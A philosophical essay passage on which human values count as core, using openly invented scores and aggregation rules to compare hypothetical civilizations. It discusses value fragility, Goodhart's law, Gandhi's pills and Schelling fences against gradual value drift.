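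An obvious explanation for why the criteria agree about care for children is that humans evolved to love their offspring. This would explain why parents make sacrifices, why societies approve, and why a mother would hate to stop loving her son. It would also partly explain why the love survives reflection, since people reflect using the feelings they already have. Some of the overlap comes from how we apply the criteria. Asking a father whether he would give up loving his children tests higher-order caring, and asking what he would accept in exchange for that love tests depth, but the questions are almost the same.

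The four criteria disagree about favouritism and about sentient beings, so they can't all be the same evidence. But universality and depth agree in all three cases, probably because a strong motive that evolved in everyone will usually show up in every society. Reflection and higher-order caring are also related, because both depend on what people endorse. If we count the four criteria as two independent pieces of evidence, the odds that care for children is core are 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. Three cases are too few to establish this pairing, but it seems more realistic than treating all four criteria as independent.

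We can also look for people in whom the suspected common cause is weak or missing. Adoptive parents love children who don't carry their genes. Many people who neither have nor want children still think every child should have someone who loves her. Their view is useful evidence because they aren't defending an attachment of their own.

### Four ways of combining the criteria

The scores in this table are invented. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a value passes a criterion if it scores at least 0.7.

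| Value | Reflective centrality | Higher-order caring | Universality | Motivational depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for one's children | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Marking deaths | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Truthfulness | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Favouring one's group | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A taste for sugar | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Concern for all sentient beings | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
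| Serving guests first | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Four rules turn these scores into four different lists.

| Rule | Core values |
|---|---|
| Require a pass on all four criteria | Care for children |
| Accept a pass on any criterion | Everything except serving guests first |
| Require an average of at least 0.6 | Care for children, marking deaths, truthfulness, favouring one's group |
| Let reflection overrule the rest | Care for children, marking deaths, truthfulness, concern for all sentient beings |

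Requiring a value to meet all four criteria suits someone whose main fear is binding descendants to our mistakes, but it excludes many core values. If each criterion correctly passes a core value 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, only 41 percent of core values will pass all four. Requiring a value to meet just one criterion lets in too many peripheral values. If each criterion correctly rejects a peripheral value 80 percent of the time, again with independent errors, 59 percent of peripheral values will pass at least one. In the table, a taste for sugar counts as a core value under this rule, so losing it would count against a civilization.

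Averaging admits favouritism and excludes concern for sentient beings. This result depends heavily on the threshold and the weights. If we raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.65, favouritism is excluded too. If we keep the threshold at 0.6 but give reflection half the total weight and divide the rest equally, favouritism falls to 0.48 and is excluded, while concern for sentient beings rises to 0.63 and is admitted. It is also unclear what the average measures. A universality score could be the share of societies that hold a value, and a reflection score the weighted share of procedures that retain it, but depth has no natural unit.

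Under the fourth rule, a value is core if its reflection score is at least 0.7 and peripheral if the score is 0.3 or less. Reflection is less conclusive between those scores, so a value there is core only if it averages at least 0.6 on the other three criteria. By this test, marking deaths is a core value and the taste for sugar is not.

The fourth rule is the best of the four, mainly because a core value is defined by people's idealized values. Reflection tests for those directly, and the other criteria are evidence about what people would conclude on reflection. The rule also handles the slaveholding society of 1700 better. Suppose that mastery over other people scored 0.2 on reflection, 0.7 on higher-order caring, 0.8 on universality and 0.9 on depth. Averaging would give 0.65 and make mastery a core value, whereas the fourth rule excludes it. But the low reflection score assumes a suitable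 way of idealizing people's values, and nobody has shown that there is only one.

Reflection can also go wrong. Suppose a brilliant moral philosopher convinced most careful people that it is unjust to love one's own children more than anyone else's. Under the fourth rule, parental love would become peripheral even if it scored perfectly on the other criteria. A doctor who gets a test result that contradicts all the patient's symptoms repeats the test, preferably at another laboratory. Similarly, if people reject on reflection a value that does very well on the other three criteria, they should reflect again, using other procedures and consulting people who haven't heard the philosopher, before giving it up.

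### Two civilizations

A list of core values doesn't tell us how to judge a civilization that keeps some of them better than others. Suppose we score each of five core values from 0, if it is gone, to 1, if it survives as fully as anyone could want. Civilization A keeps four at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Civilization B keeps all five at 0.6.

| Rule | Civilization A | Civilization B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
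| Average | 0.74 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | 0.066 | 0.078 | B, slightly |

Averaging lets a gain in one core value make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate. A gain of 0.1 in friendship cancels a loss of 0.1 in sympathy, even if hardly any sympathy is left. With five values, the complete loss of one lowers the average by at most a fifth of the scale.

Using the minimum assumes that values can't make up for one another at all. By this measure, A is no better than a civilization where all five values are at 0.1, which is hard to believe. B also wouldn't improve if four of its values rose to 1.0 and the fifth stayed at 0.6.

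With the product, halving one value cancels doubling another, and a score of 0 for any value makes the total 0. The same improvement therefore raises the total most when it is made to the weakest value. Raising A's weak value from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles A's total, while raising one of B's values from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only a sixth. The product is more plausible than either of the other rules, but its ranking of B above A isn't very secure. If A's weak value were 0.12 instead of 0.1, A would score higher, and nobody could measure a civilization's sympathy that precisely.

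The product also depends on how finely we divide the values. Suppose attachment is one of A's strong values, and we split it into two values, love of family and friendship. A then has five values at 0.9 and one at 0.1, with a product of 0.059. B has six values at 0.6, with a product of 0.047. A now scores higher than B, although neither civilization has changed.

None of the three rules takes account of which value has nearly gone. If A has lost most of its customs, most people would surely choose to live there rather than in B. If A has lost most of its consciousness, so that nine-tenths of its members feel nothing, B is much better. We can allow for this by multiplying by consciousness, because the other values depend on it, and averaging the rest:

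V = C × (average of the other four values)

The consciousness score, C, is the share of members who have experiences. The other scores describe how things go for those members. B scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If customs are A's weak value, A scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If consciousness is A's weak value, A scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The formula treats a loss of sympathy like a loss of customs, which seems too mild. If we multiply by sympathy as well and average only the other three, a version of A with little sympathy scores 0.08 and B scores 0.22. Where sympathy belongs in the formula depends on whether love and happiness are still worth much among people who don't care what happens to strangers, and arithmetic can't settle that question.

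Some people would object to scoring civilizations at all. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes MacAskill for treating kinds of experience as things to measure, score and add up. It argues that true value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about. This would be a strong objection to using scores to run a civilization, but we use them here only to see what someone has to assume to prefer A or B.

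### Whether one missing value can ruin a future

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the loss of a single dimension of human value can leave the future worthless. He describes three minds that each lack one thing. The first has no capacity for boredom and replays one perfect experience until the end of time. The second wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it becomes its own experience machine. The third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, though Yudkowsky isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

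He writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one kind of loss would. He would be happy for our descendants to be a galaxy of beings unlike us, with pleasures and goals he couldn't begin to understand, as long as their values descended from human ones in enough detail.

A simple average could not support this claim, because it limits how much any one loss can lower the result. Yudkowsky needs at least some values to work like consciousness in the formula above. Consciousness is his most convincing example. The other two losses are serious, but it is less obvious that they destroy everything. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, yet he would strongly prefer a universe full of them to one full of paperclips.

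The examples also remove a value completely, which may be an unusual way to lose one. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a civilization that has drifted for three thousand years may have a weaker or altered sense of boredom rather than none.

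The strongest argument for fragility is that a slightly wrong goal can have bad results when pursued with enormous power. Suppose a woman asks a machine for whatever text will make her laugh the most. If it can only choose from the books in her local library, she will probably get a very funny book. If it can compose anything at all, it might find a string of syllables that sends her into convulsions. Laughter is a good guide to what she wants among ordinary books but not among all possible texts. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

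This argument applies more strongly to a civilization controlled by one powerful agent than to the orbital habitats. People in the habitats neglect attachment, but nobody is rearranging the solar system to maximize the remaining values. The same missing value could therefore be fatal under such an agent but only a sad loss in the habitats.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks how far the worry about AIs with different values extends to humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as an AI that wanted only paperclips. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible,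 would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty.

Two utilitarians who define pleasure slightly differently could be in the same position, and so could a person and her later self if she falls in love or reads a book that changes her a little. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that she can trust only herself at this exact moment. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would produce a future far better than paperclips, and he takes the absurd conclusion as a reason to examine the premises.

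One possible answer is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. He puts more emphasis on the assumption that somebody gets absolute power. We have never had to find out what our neighbours would do with such power, because laws, rivals and institutions stop them from seizing it. A commenter on his essay adds that if every new person with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, which it doesn't seem to be.

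Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile can't be right about every small difference in values. If every such difference ruined the future, we couldn't endorse any descendant civilization, including the one our grandchildren will build, and few people believe that about their grandchildren. But he may well be right about some differences, and we still need criteria to work out which ones.

### How far a good future falls short of the best

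Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a conclusion that sounds like Yudkowsky's, but they measure futures against the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half that value. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live more or less as they like, war has ended and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this future could fall far short of the best. Its people might mistreat digital beings without realizing it, or ban some of the most valuable experiences as unnatural. It might also be too small, if a galaxy of flourishing people is billions of times better than one solar system.

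To show how a single flaw could do so much damage, they suggest treating value as a product of fairly independent factors. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent scores 0.48. On these assumptions, civilizations A and B would both be better than about 85 percent of futures but have less than a fifth of the value of the best feasible one. A civilization with five equal scores would need about 0.75 on each to be mostly great.

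They support the model with an example from ordinary life. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money may also have severe depression. Only one thing is wrong, but her life may be much closer to an average life than to the best lives. This is persuasive because depression also lessens what she gets from her friends and money. Lacking an ear for music wouldn't do that, so the example supports multiplying by some factors but not all.

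Moorhouse and MacAskill also list serious faults that people with different moral views find in the present world. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, socialists object to extreme inequality, and environmentalists object to the destruction of species. These examples show how often a society has one enormous flaw according to a given moral view. But no single view has to include every item, and the list is long partly because we are uncertain which view is right, so we can't simply multiply all the items together.

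More fundamentally, the claim that decent futures are worth only a small fraction of the best ones depends on the scale, and a ranking alone can't justify the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles, with extinction at 0. If B has 16 percent of the value of the best feasible future, then a 20 percent chance of that future, with extinction otherwise, is better than B for certain. Most people would refuse that gamble. They could avoid this conclusion by using the fifth root of the product, which always gives the same ranking. B would then score 0.60 against 0.86 for the best feasible future, and the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of success were above 70 percent.

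Their other arguments don't rely on this model. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable universe in nearly the best way. If value instead has a ceiling that a smaller civilization could approach, it matters how goods and bads combine. Suppose each unit of good closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1, and each unit of bad closes half the remaining distance to a floor of −1. A society with five units of good and nothing bad scores 0.97. Another has ten units of good and one of bad. If we score the good and the bad separately and then subtract, it gets 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5. If we subtract first, it has nine units of good and scores 0.998.

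If good and bad are scored separately, even a small amount of horror greatly lowers a future's score, so few futures would be mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before scoring is less strict, but it has the strange result that a million galaxies of misery could cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, and one happy solar system would then make the whole future mostly great. How bad things are counted also matters for A and B, because a scale from 0 to 1 can record a lack of sympathy but not the presence of a torture chamber.

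Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a future that is far from the best can still be one we would endorse. They accept that such futures could be wonderful in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's claim is more worrying for anyone judging descendants, because he thinks some futures would contain almost nothing of worth. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

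### Gandhi's pills

A civilization that was excellent in every respect could turn into A without anyone choosing it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Alexander then imagines offering him the same sum for a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi accepts, because he still won't hurt anybody if he is slightly less pacifist, and the money could save lives.

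Suppose that Gandhi is comfortable with losing 5 percent of his original reluctance but no more, so he plans to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who has taken five pills cares a little less about non-violence, and he is comfortable with losing another 5 percent. He takes five more, and each later Gandhi does the same. The last one kills everyone he meets, even though each earlier Gandhi approved of the next few pills.

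Something similar could happen over many generations. Suppose each generation cares 5 percent less about strangers than its parents did and doesn't mind the difference. Sympathy would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 43 generations, or a little over a thousand years, though no parents would have seen more than a small change in their children.

Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a limit that someone commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear to stop after five pills, or he could give a friend his most treasured possessions to destroy if he ever takes a sixth. The limit is fairly arbitrary, but it works if he can commit himself to it before the pills change him. The term comes from Schelling points, which are options that people settle on because they stand out. For a civilization, "every child has at least one lasting carer" would be a better fence than "attachment must stay above 0.8",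 because people can see when somebody breaks it. Germany's ban on amending the principle of human dignity is a fence of this kind.

Fences can also protect people's values when nobody's values have changed. In another of Alexander's examples, fifty-one small religions each have 1 percent of the population, and the remaining 49 percent are atheists who hate religion. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists might not object to a ban on Taoism, or later to bans on Sikhism and Jainism. The atheists would then outnumber the believers who still have a say, and could ban Zoroastrianism too. People who each care about a different core value could make the same mistake by defending only their own.

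Fences against gradual changes in values also stop improvements. A slaveholder in 1700 might have accepted slightly better treatment for the people he enslaved, his great-grandson gradual emancipation, and a later descendant full equality. If the slaveholder had foreseen this, he might have built a fence to prevent it.

### Whose approval counts

*Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* gives a simple way to describe both cases. A person with one set of values rates every other set by how desirable it would be to have those values instead. Gandhi might rate his own values 10, those he would have after taking five pills 9, and those of the murderer 0. After five pills, he would rate his new values 10 and those he would have after ten pills 9. Each step looks like a small loss that the money outweighs, but by the original Gandhi's standards the whole series is a catastrophe.

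How highly future people would rate their own values is a poor test of those values, since even a murderer may be delighted with himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be very satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If satisfaction were enough, our descendants could make any future pass the test by lowering their standards.

Requiring approval at every step instead would fail in Gandhi's case. A comment on the forum post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests two safeguards for people who can alter their own minds. A person could try out a change, return to her previous state, and then decide from a record of the trial whether to make the change permanent. Or she could keep a copy of roughly her original self, whose consent she would need for any major change in belief. The trial would reveal that a pill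 had a horrible side effect, but it wouldn't stop Gandhi's slide, because the most recent Gandhi would decide after each trial. The copy would stop it, because he would compare every proposal with the starting point.

But a copy of the slaveholder would have stopped abolition. The landscape model doesn't distinguish these cases, and according to the post that proposes it, explaining how abolishing slavery differs from brainwashing would require a richer model. Most importantly, the model leaves out what caused each step. Gandhi gets a pill and a million dollars, but neither gives him any reason to think killing is less bad than he believed. The slaveholder's descendants may have read memoirs by people who escaped slavery, or seen former slaves run farms and newspapers, which would have given them reasons to change their minds about slavery.

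So the original holder's approval should count, but only after he has had a chance to learn what later generations learned. This matches the definition of an endorsable future, which relies on idealized values. If we showed the original Gandhi the whole series of pills at once, along with everything the later Gandhis discovered, he would still refuse. A slaveholder who heard everything that persuaded his descendants might change his mind. If he didn't, the people he enslaved would still have a say.

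We could apply the same approach to the habitats. If their ancestors gave up lasting attachments over forty generations, we would want to know what persuaded each generation to go a little further. They might have found that children with one devoted carer grew up cruel to everyone else, which would at least be a reason worth considering. If the records show only that each step made the rota easier to staff, the steps were more like Gandhi's pills.
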